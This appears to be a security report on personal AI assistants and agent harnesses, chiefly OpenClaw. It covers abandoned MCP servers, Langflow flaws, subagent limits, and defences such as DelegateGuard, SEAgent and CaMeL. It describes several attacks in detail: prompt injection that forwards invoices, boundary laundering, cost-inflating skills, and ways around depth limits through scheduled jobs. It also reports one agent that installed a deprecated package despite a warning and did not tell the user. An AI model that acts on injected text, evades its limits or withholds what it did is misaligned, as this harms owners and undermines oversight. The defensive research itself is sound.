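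The study included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, among others, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

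Glow found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets an assistant control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the server start any program in place of the browser, so an attacker can run commands through an assistant that has permission to browse. The maintainers replied that they would not fix an archived project. Nobody has reported attacks using these flaws, but people and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

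Having the assistant look up a package before installing it may not help. In one session, an agent checked the package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Security software is also likely to miss the problem, because the flaws have no CVE numbers and the installation looks routine.

Some common advice also fails here. OX recommends installing servers only from official directories, but Anthropic's reference servers were as official as any and still had flaws. Pinning an abandoned server to a known version would preserve its existing vulnerabilities, so the owner also has to check that someone still fixes the server.

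### Langflow's open login

Langflow is an open-source program from IBM for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. It often stores keys for models, databases and cloud accounts. On 28 October 2026, IBM disclosed two flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 that attackers could exploit without an account. Each has a severity score of 9.8.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-93680, was in Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default so that people running Langflow on their own computer didn't need a password. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that anyone who could reach the program over a network received the same administrator session. An earlier fix had shortened these sessions but hadn't stopped strangers from getting them.

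The second, CVE-2026-110186, allowed attackers to run code on the server through Langflow's MCP features. Langflow's login made every visitor an administrator, and administrators could run code by design. According to Trent, an administrator session gave access to MCP tools for creating and running workflows, which can contain Python code.

IBM describes an earlier flaw with the same combination, CVE-2026-9198, in which the automatic login gave a stranger an administrator token and a different feature ran the code. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that in June an intruder used two other Langflow flaws to look for stored keys to models, cloud accounts and databases. In mid-October, shortly before IBM's disclosure, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit yet another.

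Nobody had reported attacks using the two October flaws by early November, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026). A public testing tool could already use the first flaw to list a server's MCP tools, but not to run code. Version 1.13.0 fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default, and IBM offers no other remedy. Updating doesn't protect keys that were already stolen, so anyone whose copy was open to the internet should also replace every key stored in it.

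### What to check before connecting a server

The owner of the example assistant should first check where the server comes from. They should follow the link on the notes company's own website instead of searching a marketplace or letting the assistant choose. If the code is public, the owner should check that the project isn't archived and has had recent security fixes. An assistant can help with these checks, but the owner should open the project page and confirm the package name before anything is installed.

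For a local server, the owner should read the whole command that the client will run. The command should name the expected package and an exact version, which the owner then has to update deliberately. If the owner doesn't understand part of the command, the safest choice is not to run it. A sandbox limits the damage if the server is hostile or faulty.

A remote server should send the owner to a login page at the company's real web address. The consent page should list only the permissions the job needs. For example, a briefing that reads notes doesn't need permission to delete them. A request for full or administrator access is a good reason to stop. If the service offers only a static key, the owner should create one just for this assistant, with read-only access where possible. It also helps to know in advance where to revoke the key or connection, because that page is hard to find in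 a hurry.

The owner should also ask which other accounts the server will use. A notes server given access to the mailbox keeps it even when the assistant isn't running, so a flaw in the notes company's software could expose the mail. The owner can avoid this by leaving the mailbox unconnected and having the assistant copy the few emails worth keeping into the notes.

Someone who runs their own server should also try connecting to it from a device outside the home network, without logging in. If the server returns a list of its tools, a stranger can get the same list and can probably call those tools. The server should accept connections only from the local machine unless the owner has a reason to open it, in which case it should require a login.

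## Limits on recursion, parallel work and running time

An assistant can harm its owner by doing too much work. Model providers usually charge by the token, and an agent resends its whole context to the model at every step. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that routine OpenClaw tasks have run up very large bills because the agent kept processing big files and nothing capped the cost of a single task. Delegation can make this worse, even without an attacker. *LCM* (2026), which describes a way of managing long contexts, explains that an agent may hand its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt. The subagent then does the same, and the chain keeps growing without any agent doing the work.

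OpenClaw can limit how deep such a chain goes, how many subagents a session has, and how long each one runs. Its default limits on depth and parallel work became much looser during 2026.

### How large a tree of subagents can grow

The main session has depth 0, the subagents it starts have depth 1, their subagents have depth 2, and so on. If the depth limit is d and every session above that depth starts c children, the total number of sessions is

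N(d, c) = 1 + c + c² + … + cᵈ = Σ cⁱ, for i from 0 to d.

| Setting in OpenClaw | Depth | Children per session | Sessions in a full tree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default in May 2026 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One further level | 2 | 5 | 31 |
| Default since September 2026 | 5 | 5 | 3,906 |
| Highest permitted values | 5 | 20 | 3,368,421 |

In May, OpenClaw didn't let subagents start their own subagents by default, and it recommended a depth of 2 for most uses. By September, it had raised the default depth to 5, the highest value it permits. For an owner who kept the default, the largest possible tree grew from 6 sessions to 3,906. A task such as comparing boiler prices would hardly need that many, but a model that delegates badly, or on an attacker's instructions, could now start them. Lowering the limit also takes the delegation tools away from existing subagents that have reached the new maximum depth.

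### How many subagents run at once

In the May documentation, all ordinary subagents shared one queue, which could run eight at a time. With the default depth of 1, a single parent's five children could all run together. In a full tree of depth 2, eight of the 30 subagents would run while the others waited. The queue slowed a large tree down but didn't reduce its cost. If each subagent took one minute, the largest permitted tree would take about 292 days to finish.

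OpenClaw has since changed the limit of eight so that, as of October, each session that starts subagents has its own queue with eight places and no limit covers the gateway as a whole, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. Since a session can have only five active children by default, the limit of eight has no effect unless the owner raises the limit on children. If every parent kept working while its children ran, all 3,905 subagents in a full default tree could run at the same time. The gateway's machine would probably run out of capacity or hit the model provider's rate limits first, and the owner's ordinary messages might then go unanswered too.

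The per-session queues prevent one busy conversation from holding up the subagents of another. OpenClaw could keep them and add an overall limit for the whole gateway.

### What the limits leave out

The limit on children applies only to active children, so a parent can start five, wait for them to finish and start five more. If each takes a minute, the parent can start 300 subagents an hour without breaking the limit, even at depth 1. The formula therefore gives the size of one full tree, but a session that replaces finished children can start many more subagents.

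Long-running children were once a gap too. According to an earlier version of the same page, OpenClaw stopped counting an unfinished run after two hours, or after its time limit plus a short grace period if that was longer, so a parent whose children were still working could start others. Since October, a run counts for as long as the gateway can verify that it is alive. OpenClaw also used to block new subagents once 50 finished results were waiting for delivery. It now only warns about the backlog, which removes a crude but useful limit.

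In the May documentation, a subagent had no time limit by default. OpenClaw had removed a ten-minute limit in *Agents*, an early 2026 code change, because the limit was cutting off long jobs. The owner can set a default limit, but the parent can specify a different one when it starts a child, and the early 2026 code accepted a request for no limit at all. A manipulated parent may therefore be able to override the owner's setting. Similarly, the owner can choose a cheap default model for subagents, but the parent can still request an expensive one.

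OpenClaw does limit the total number of one kind of subagent. OpenClaw's *Swarm* describes "collector" children, which a parent or a script starts in large batches and then gathers results from. A group of collectors can have 32 running at once, 50 alive and 200 in total over its lifetime. Collectors don't count toward the parent's limit of five ordinary children. In the original design, OpenClaw's *Swarms*, the feature was off by default and allowed eight collectors to run at once. It is now on by default. The total of 200 is a better safeguard against a runaway loop than a limit on active children, but it applies to each group separately, so a parent that starts several groups may be able to exceed it.

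### Scheduled jobs start new trees

A subagent that could schedule a job might bypass the depth limit, because the job would run later without a parent. As of October, OpenClaw removes the scheduling tool from subagents at every depth. The November exemption for visible sessions may weaken this rule, and a subagent with unrestricted command-line access might get around it.

The main assistant can still create jobs, and a scheduled run can start subagents. The scheduled run's depth almost certainly starts at 0, though this is inferred from the code because the documentation doesn't state it. In the early 2026 code, OpenClaw first looks for a depth stored with the session. If it finds none, it adds one to the parent's depth. If no parent is recorded either, it counts the subagent markers in the session's key. A later fix for scheduled sessions describes their keys as beginning with `agent:main:cron`,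 which contains no such marker.

Suppose the owner asks for a check every half hour, and each check starts five subagents. The daily load is

48 × (1 + 5) = 288 runs.

If those subagents each start five more, the daily total rises to 48 × 31, or 1,488. Each check stays within the limits, and none of the limits applies to a whole day.

An isolated scheduled run that uses a model has a default time limit of 60 minutes, according to OpenClaw, but its subagents continue after it times out. Subagents from the 07:00 check may still be working when the 07:30 check starts, and the new check can probably run five more at once because it has a new session.

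All this activity also takes up the owner's attention. If one in twenty of the 288 runs sends a question or an alert, the owner gets about 14 a day, and a harmful request is easier to miss among them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". The paper is about organizations, and one person with a phone has even less capacity. Collectors refuse any action that needs approval, so a batch of 50 can't produce 50 prompts.

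### Attacks that run up the bill

The best measurements on OpenClaw come from *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a malicious skill and installed it on version 2026.4.27. The skill claimed that a data provider required a verification procedure, and made the model complete several rounds of it before releasing the answer. If the model made a mistake, it had to repeat the round. In most tests the owner still got the correct answer, so the only signs of the attack were the delay, the extra tool calls and the bill.

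| Model | Ordinary request | With the skill at its most demanding | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times, without a correct answer |

In the most expensive case, Gemini generated only 1,273 tokens, but its input grew from 13,337 tokens to 218,697. Nearly all the extra cost came from repeatedly sending the growing conversation to the model, so capping the length of its replies would have saved very little. The dollar figures are upper bounds because providers often charge less for recently processed input, which made up most of the input here.

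Dong and colleagues turned off scheduled runs to protect their own budget, but their prices allow a rough estimate of what those runs would cost. If each of the 288 daily runs cost as much as an ordinary request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the owner would pay about $54 a day. With the skill active in every run, the owner would pay about $291 a day.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) achieves a similar effect without a skill, using a malicious MCP server that gets the model to make a long series of tool calls but still lets it finish the task correctly. *LoopTrap* (2026) uses injected text to interfere with an agent's judgment of whether it has finished. Across eight agent frameworks and 60 tasks, the attack made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average.

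Even one large tool result can be expensive if it stays in the conversation, a problem that *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls recurring cost. A 20,000-token web page that stays in context for 30 more model calls adds 600,000 input tokens. Forking multiplies this total because each forked subagent starts with its own copy of the page.

Attackers can also target delegation. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested web pages that first got a group of agents to reveal their roles, then used those roles to make the agents hand a task back and forth until the run failed. The attack had no effect on a single agent with the same task, tools and browser. Against groups running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 80% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack, and detected it 92% of the time. Adding warnings to the prompt cut the attack's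 success rate against one model from 100% to 8%, but helped the others only modestly.

Malla and Siby used the CrewAI framework, and their result may not carry over to OpenClaw, where ordinary subagents can't send messages to other sessions and the depth limit ends any chain of delegation. A parent could still keep giving the same job to a new child each time the previous one reported that another agent should do it. Neither the depth limit nor the limit on active children would stop that loop.

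### Stopping a tree that is already running

If the owner sends `/stop` in the chat where the work began, OpenClaw cancels that session's work, clears its queue and cancels its active subagents at every level. It reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it couldn't, and the owner has to retry the failures. Some interfaces behave differently. For example, an abort request sent to the gateway without naming a run doesn't reach the subagents.

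Child subagents also keep running if the parent finishes or times out. This can be useful, since a long search shouldn't end because the assistant has answered another question. But these orphaned subagents keep spending money after the conversation looks finished, and the owner may have to cancel them individually. Commands that a subagent deliberately started in the background keep running even after a cascade stop.

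Stopping the chat probably won't stop a scheduled job, which normally runs in a separate session. If the owner cancels only the job's current run, the schedule will start another. The owner should disable the job first, then stop its current run and any remaining subagents.

Restarting the gateway does not reliably stop a runaway tree of subagents, because OpenClaw treats the restart as an interruption and resumes unfinished subagents after confirming that the person who started them still has the necessary authority. Subagents that the owner explicitly stopped stay stopped, so it is safer to send the stop command before restarting. Changing the gateway's password or token also prevents OpenClaw from resuming work that someone started with the old one.

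Stopping a subagent doesn't undo what it has already done outside the assistant. If five subagents are emailing heating firms for quotes and the owner stops them after three messages have gone out, those three firms will still reply. Recovery after a crash can even repeat an action. OpenClaw records each attempt to deliver a scheduled message so that it doesn't blindly send the message again after a crash. It offers no such guarantee for commands and other tools, so a payment tool needs its own protection against paying the same bill twice.

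### Limits in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Claude Code and OpenClaw both have a maximum depth of five levels. Kno2gether, an independent guide, dates Claude Code's limit to version 2.1.172 in June 2026. The two differ in what happens when the parent finishes. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, the session closed when the main agent ended its turn, cutting off subagents that were still working. This leaves fewer orphaned subagents but can waste work the user has already paid for. The researchers kept the session open in later runs.

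The same experiments show that a cheap default model is a weak limit when the main agent can override it. Subagents ran on Haiku 4.5 by default, but the main agent could choose the larger Opus 5.5, and on one task it did so for 17 of 32 subagents.

Codex gives the model tools to start, resume, wait for and close subagents. When Codex runs beneath OpenClaw, its own subagents follow Codex's limits, so lowering OpenClaw's limits doesn't restrict them. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a maximum number of turns and a deadline, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). When the deadline passes, the subagent gets one last turn to report what it has found. That is a sensible compromise for the boiler comparison, since even three prices would be useful to the owner.

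### Budgets that cover the whole tree

None of OpenClaw's limits on depth, number of children or running time is set in money or tokens. When a subagent finishes, OpenClaw reports its token use, and an estimated cost if the owner has entered the model's prices, but the money has already been spent.

*L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which every parent lends part of its own budget to its children. Suppose the owner allows 200,000 tokens for the price comparison. If the assistant lends 30,000 to each of five subagents, it has 50,000 left, and the harness rejects a request to lend 60,000 more. Unused tokens return to the parent when a child retires. The subagents together can't use more than the original 200,000 tokens, however many the tree contains.

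A manipulated subagent can still waste its share of the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its scheme and recommends adding rate limits, a cap for each child and a maximum depth. Retries need a limit too. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give each step of a task a single-use budget, plus a shared, non-refillable reserve for recovering from errors. For a scheduled job, the harness would also need a daily cap, since a job that gets a new budget every half hour gets 48 a day.

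*LCM* tries to prevent pointless delegation. A subagent that wants to start another must declare which work it is handing over and which it will keep, so that the job shrinks at every level. The paper's evaluation found no runaway delegation, even without a fixed depth limit. But the model writes the declaration, and a manipulated model could list work as kept and never do it. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits a job among parallel subagents, so it wouldn't prevent a very wide tree of subagents.

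Existing settings give owners a good deal of control. For an agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying both the scheduling tool and the tool that starts subagents. An assistant that needs to delegate rarely needs a depth greater than 1, and a default time limit of 15 minutes is ample for a task such as comparing boiler prices. The owner should also set a spending limit with the model provider if it offers one, because that limit applies even if the assistant ignores or misconfigures its own limit.

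## Restricting delegated permissions and separating trust boundaries

A spending limit caps how much money a misled assistant can spend, but it won't stop the assistant from emailing the owner's invoices to a stranger, which costs almost nothing. To prevent that kind of harm, a harness has to restrict what each run may do and control which text can influence it. Researchers built and tested systems for both purposes in 2026, while OpenClaw relies mostly on coarser boundaries that the owner has to set up.

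### What attenuation leaves open

Under attenuation, a child's permissions never exceed its parent's. A careful harness also removes whatever the child's task doesn't need. If P(a) is the set of actions that agent a may take, and N(t) is the set that task t needs, then

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ N(t).

Without N(t), a child with an exact copy of its parent's permissions would satisfy the rule.

Suppose the assistant starts a subagent to read the overnight mail for the 07:00 briefing:

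- P(parent) = {search mail, read mail, send mail, start subagents}
- N(t) = {search mail, read mail}
- P(child) = {search mail, read mail}

A child agent reads a message containing an instruction to forward the March invoices to an outside address. It has no tool for sending mail, but it tells the parent agent that the accountant needs the invoices at that address by nine o'clock. The parent acts on this report and sends them. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, so a harness that checks only permissions would not block the email.

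Information-flow control closes this gap by tracking the text as well. The harness records the sources of every value, and a value made from several others inherits all their sources:

S(y) = S(x₁) ∪ S(x₂) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ).

The child's report would then be labeled with the source "stranger's email", and so would the address the parent copied from it. A rule could block private files from being sent to any address with that label.

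Tracking the source of data is hard once a language model processes it, because anything the model writes after reading a hostile message may reflect that message. A cautious harness therefore has to attach the message's source to all of the model's later output. An assistant that has read one inbox would have almost no trusted output left, and a strict rule on untrusted output would stop most of its useful work.

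### Permissions tied to a purpose

DelegateGuard applies attenuation to the destinations of data as well as to tools. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is its purpose. L is the set of data labels it may handle, such as "private email", O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of sinks, or destinations, it may send data to. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether the grant is revoked. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's, its L, O and S must be subsets of the parent's, and its d must be smaller. A monitor outside the model checks every tool call, message, memory write and delegation against the grant. Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it, so a subagent can't resume work after the owner cancels the task.

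This resembles the capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed, but Tran-Truong and colleagues built theirs and tested it on five office workflows, each with one legitimate destination. The table shows the results for scripted agents that always attempted the attack.

| Defense | Attacked workflows that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| A fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
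| Data labels alone | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

In a separate test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and all 45 legitimate runs succeeded. Each check took one or two microseconds.

DelegateGuard did not reduce leaks compared with a simple list of permitted destinations. It did block all ten attempts in a separate set of cases, while the list blocked none. In five of these cases, an agent tried to continue after the user had canceled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

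All the remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the legitimate destination was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data cannot prevent such leaks, because if it permits a harmless comment, it also permits one containing a secret. The 20% therefore mostly reflects the choice of workflows, since one of the five had a public destination. When the researchers added three more workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When they treated every destination as internal, none did.

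A grant like this would work well for the briefing. The task only needs to send to the owner's chat, so the harness could block even the parent agent from emailing anyone, and the false report about the accountant would have no effect. Replying to the plumber is harder to protect. The plumber's address has to be a permitted destination, and if an attacker has taken over that account, the assistant could include other private mail in its reply.

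Someone also has to write the grants, because DelegateGuard takes them from templates and doesn't work out what a free-form request requires. This is a serious limitation for an assistant whose owner may ask for anything. In tests of configuration mistakes, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded when the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination "for convenience", and the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions when they put the wrong label on the data.

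### Rules about where information has been

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that takes the route of information into account. It uses mandatory access control, a central policy that applies to every agent and that no agent can change. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is private and whether anyone has vetted that output. SEAgent also keeps a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others, and checks it against the policy's rules before each tool call.

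One rule denies a call if information from an unvetted outside source has reached a tool that can change something or run a program, and the action is at least moderately sensitive. In the invoice attack, the graph would contain the path

mail search → reader → main assistant → send mail.

If the mail search is labeled as unvetted and sending as sensitive, SEAgent would block the email regardless of how the reader worded its report. It would also block a legitimate reply to the plumber, which follows almost the same path. The policy can prompt the user instead of blocking the action, and the user can choose to always allow a particular flow. For an assistant that answers mail, that choice could also let through the email the attacker wants sent.

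On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an undefended agent and 0% with SEAgent. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the success rate against the undefended agent ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the attack, and was 0% with SEAgent. The researchers wrote the rules for these kinds of attack and checked the labels by hand, so these results show how SEAgent performs when it is configured well.

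Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, a separate set of everyday tool tasks. In one version of the test, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools, but did so on 5.1% of those with three or more. A second version included SEAgent's memory component, which chooses what to carry over from earlier turns. Overall correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and correctness on two-tool tasks from 74.4% to 50.0%. One-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about a third more tokens. In longer conversations between several agents, the memory component cut token use by 32% to 39% because it carried over less history.

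Those multi-agent tests ran without the security rules, so they don't measure how often SEAgent would interrupt legitimate delegation. The evidence that SEAgent stops attacks between agents is a single case study, which is too little to estimate a success rate. In it, a malicious browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, following the same pattern as the invoice attack. SEAgent traced the request to the unverified browser agent and blocked it.

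### Planning before reading

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", avoids much of this problem by keeping hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using two models. A planning model turns the owner's request into a program before the second model reads the mail. The second model has no tools and can only fill in values that the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that hostile text can change the value of a variable but can't send instructions to the planner.

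For the briefing, the program would fetch the mail, have the second model summarize it and deliver the summary to the owner. It would have no step for forwarding invoices, so an instruction in an email couldn't make it forward them.

This protection breaks down when agents delegate to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator directed both. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. That instruction never reached the orchestrator's planner, but the planner's program inserted the summary, which carried the instruction, into the task for the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole task as trusted and added the email to its plan.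 The paper calls this "boundary laundering".

A proof also shows that the problem is general. Suppose an agent can use a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent has a child agent, some request will lead it to put that text into the child's task. If it has a parent agent, some request will lead the parent to call the agent twice and use its first answer in the second task. Either way, untrusted text becomes an instruction. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such ordinary requests.

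The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into a message and its content. The child agent's planner sees the message, such as "send the recipient the supplied content". Multi-CaMeL passes the content separately, with its provenance attached, as a value the planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among subagents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

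| Model | Attack success with no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. Most of the improvement with CaMeL came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without it, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model might do better than this fixed set.

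On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. A user might naturally ask an assistant to "read the plumber's email and do whatever is needed for Thursday", but no planner can plan that whole task without reading the email.

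Fixing the plan in advance also doesn't ensure that the values used in it are correct. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home assistant running CaMeL whose owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Hostile text in the message supplied the attacker's ID, and the assistant followed its plan and gave the attacker access. CaMeL can restrict where values come from, but here the owner wanted the ID to come from the message. SEAgent's rule would block the attack if the message tool were labeled as unvetted, but it would then also stop the assistant from giving the daughter access.

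In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost flexibility. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material and passes short hints to a "Safe Agent", which takes the actions and can change its plan as it goes. The harness limits the length of each hint and scans it for injections. This defence relies on strong models being hard to manipulate with a few words, which seems plausible for injected commands. It does not stop a false bank account number, which easily fits in a hint.

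### What existing identity systems lack

Enforcing any of these limits across several services requires each service to identify the calling agent and determine how much authority it received. *Delegation Without Trust*, which two employees of the security company VotalAI wrote in August 2026, checks whether current software can do this. It assumes that an attacker completely controls a model's output and sets out eight requirements, including authority that narrows at every handover, credentials that work only for the agent they were issued to, prompt revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

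Three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. MCP's authorization rules met some of the requirements because they tie tokens to a server and support short token lifetimes, but they don't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Developers have to add these controls, and many probably don't realize they have to.

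The researchers also compared nine identity and delegation standards and found that none covers the whole list, although the parts needed for agents that delegate to other agents exist separately. OAuth Token Exchange can record that one party is acting for another, but only partly supports narrowing the delegated authority. Macaroons, a type of credential to which any holder can add restrictions, narrow authority well but only partly tie it to a particular holder.

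To show that this is feasible, the researchers built a small broker that issues a narrower, short-lived credential at each handover and checks every tool call. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited its parent's credential. The researchers acknowledge that the size of this reduction depends on how large an environment they chose to simulate. More usefully, the number of actions a subagent could perform depended on its task, however many other tools existed. Each decision took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the tests didn't include a live model.

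The paper reports that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can only block those that require a permission the agent wasn't granted. The broker wouldn't have stopped the parent agent in the invoice example, which had permission to send mail.

### One gateway, one trust domain

OpenClaw supports a single owner, or a team whose members trust one another, for each gateway. It doesn't try to separate people or agents that distrust each other within one installation. A session's key, for instance, only directs messages to the right conversation and gives no protection against someone who knows it. Stronger separation calls for another gateway, preferably under a different operating-system user or on a different machine.

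As of September 2026, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can by default list, read, search and send messages to every session on the gateway, including those of other agents and users. A sandboxed session can see only itself and the sessions it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. A separate agent for reading mail may therefore be less isolated than its owner thinks. Unless the owner restricts its session tools, a hostile email could lead the agent to search the main assistant's conversations or send the assistant a message.

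OpenClaw doesn't count this default as a vulnerability, because everything on one gateway is inside the same trust boundary. It also closes reports that demonstrate only prompt injection, because its security model already assumes that an attacker can manipulate the language model. The reporter has to show that one of the controls meant to contain the model has failed.

Critics object that few of those controls are active. In HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, a web-page attack ran a script without the user's approval and outside any sandbox. Brauchler (2026) argues in *Securing Agentic AI*, a critique from the security consultancy NCC Group, that an agent should lose access to powerful tools once it has read untrusted material, and that OpenClaw has few ways to enforce this. He adds that subagents don't solve the problem, because they can return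 poisoned answers to the parent agent.

Since Brauchler wrote in February, OpenClaw has added restrictions on scheduled jobs and external mail, but command approvals and the sandbox are still off by default. Add-ons don't necessarily provide the missing protection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) finds that NemoClaw, a security layer for OpenClaw, hardens the environment but doesn't separate instructions from data or track information between tool calls.

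OpenClaw's rule for closing reports is a poor measure of the product's safety. HiddenLayer's attack bypassed no sandbox or approval because a default installation has neither. Under this rule, a product with fewer controls has fewer vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's case would be stronger if new installations had a sandbox on by default.

### Where OpenClaw does distrust the model

OpenClaw took a stricter view when the model could change the gateway's own settings. The guard on those settings relied on an incomplete list of forbidden changes, which led to two security advisories in spring 2026. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* covers the guard's failure, fixed in version 2026.4.20, to protect the sandbox policy, the list of MCP servers and several other settings. The second, *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, covers further gaps that remained until version 2026.4.23. OSV rates the second advisory as high severity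 and explains that the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, even when it is working for the owner.

OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings changes with a short list of permitted ones, mainly for prompts and models, so new settings were protected unless someone added them to the list. By September, the model's gateway tool could no longer write settings at all, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. It can still read them, but only for the owner, because they may reveal secrets.

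The advisory is consistent with the rule about prompt injection, since the injection got past a control that OpenClaw had built. But the same change might not count as a vulnerability if a manipulated model made it by editing the settings file from the command line, which the default permissions probably allow. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator, so the stricter gateway tool mainly protects owners who have also restricted commands and file access.

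OpenClaw also restricts which tools programs can call over the network. In March 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) reported that a logged-in caller could use the gateway's web interface to start agents and send messages into their sessions. OpenClaw now blocks both actions there by default, along with access to the command line and tools that schedule jobs, change the gateway, control paired devices, or write, move or delete files. Its documentation equates starting an agent remotely with running code on the machine.

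Yet an assistant that has just read a stranger's email can often use several of the same tools. OpenClaw bases the restriction on who is calling, regardless of what the caller has read. The owner's assistant may be more dangerous while reading malicious emails than a remote program with the gateway's password.

### Separations an owner can set up

The restricted mail reader that OpenClaw recommends is the most useful separation for the example assistant. The owner should run the reader in a sandbox and limit which agents can exchange messages. OpenClaw treats an empty list of permitted pairs as permission for every pair, so the owner has to name the allowed pairs or turn off messaging between agents.

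The remaining risk is the answer the reader subagent sends back, which is safest when it is very short. Brauchler suggests using one subagent per email, with no tools, that returns only true or false for whether the message is urgent. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of those two values. The worst an attacker can do is get an email marked as urgent. If the reader also picked one of five categories, each email would still have only ten possible answers, so an attacker could not use the answer to pass instructions to the main assistant. The harness could then show the owner the original subject lines without passing them through the main assistant.

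If the reader can answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", the owner loses the summary, which may be the main reason for having a briefing. The reader also can't report whether the plumber's price includes installation. A sensible compromise is to let the reader write a full summary for the owner but pass only the checked values to the assistant. In OpenClaw, the owner must keep the summary out of the main chat, because the scheduler normally adds announced results to the chat's history.

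Separate gateways provide a stronger boundary. The owner could run one gateway that reads mail and browses the web, and another that handles payments and private documents. Each needs its own credentials, since a shared mailbox login would let both read the same mail. They should also run under separate operating-system users, or a command started by one could open the other's files. The owner then has two systems to update and two assistants that don't share memory. To pay an invoice from the mail, the owner has to copy the details across, which is tedious but gives them a chance to notice a new account number.

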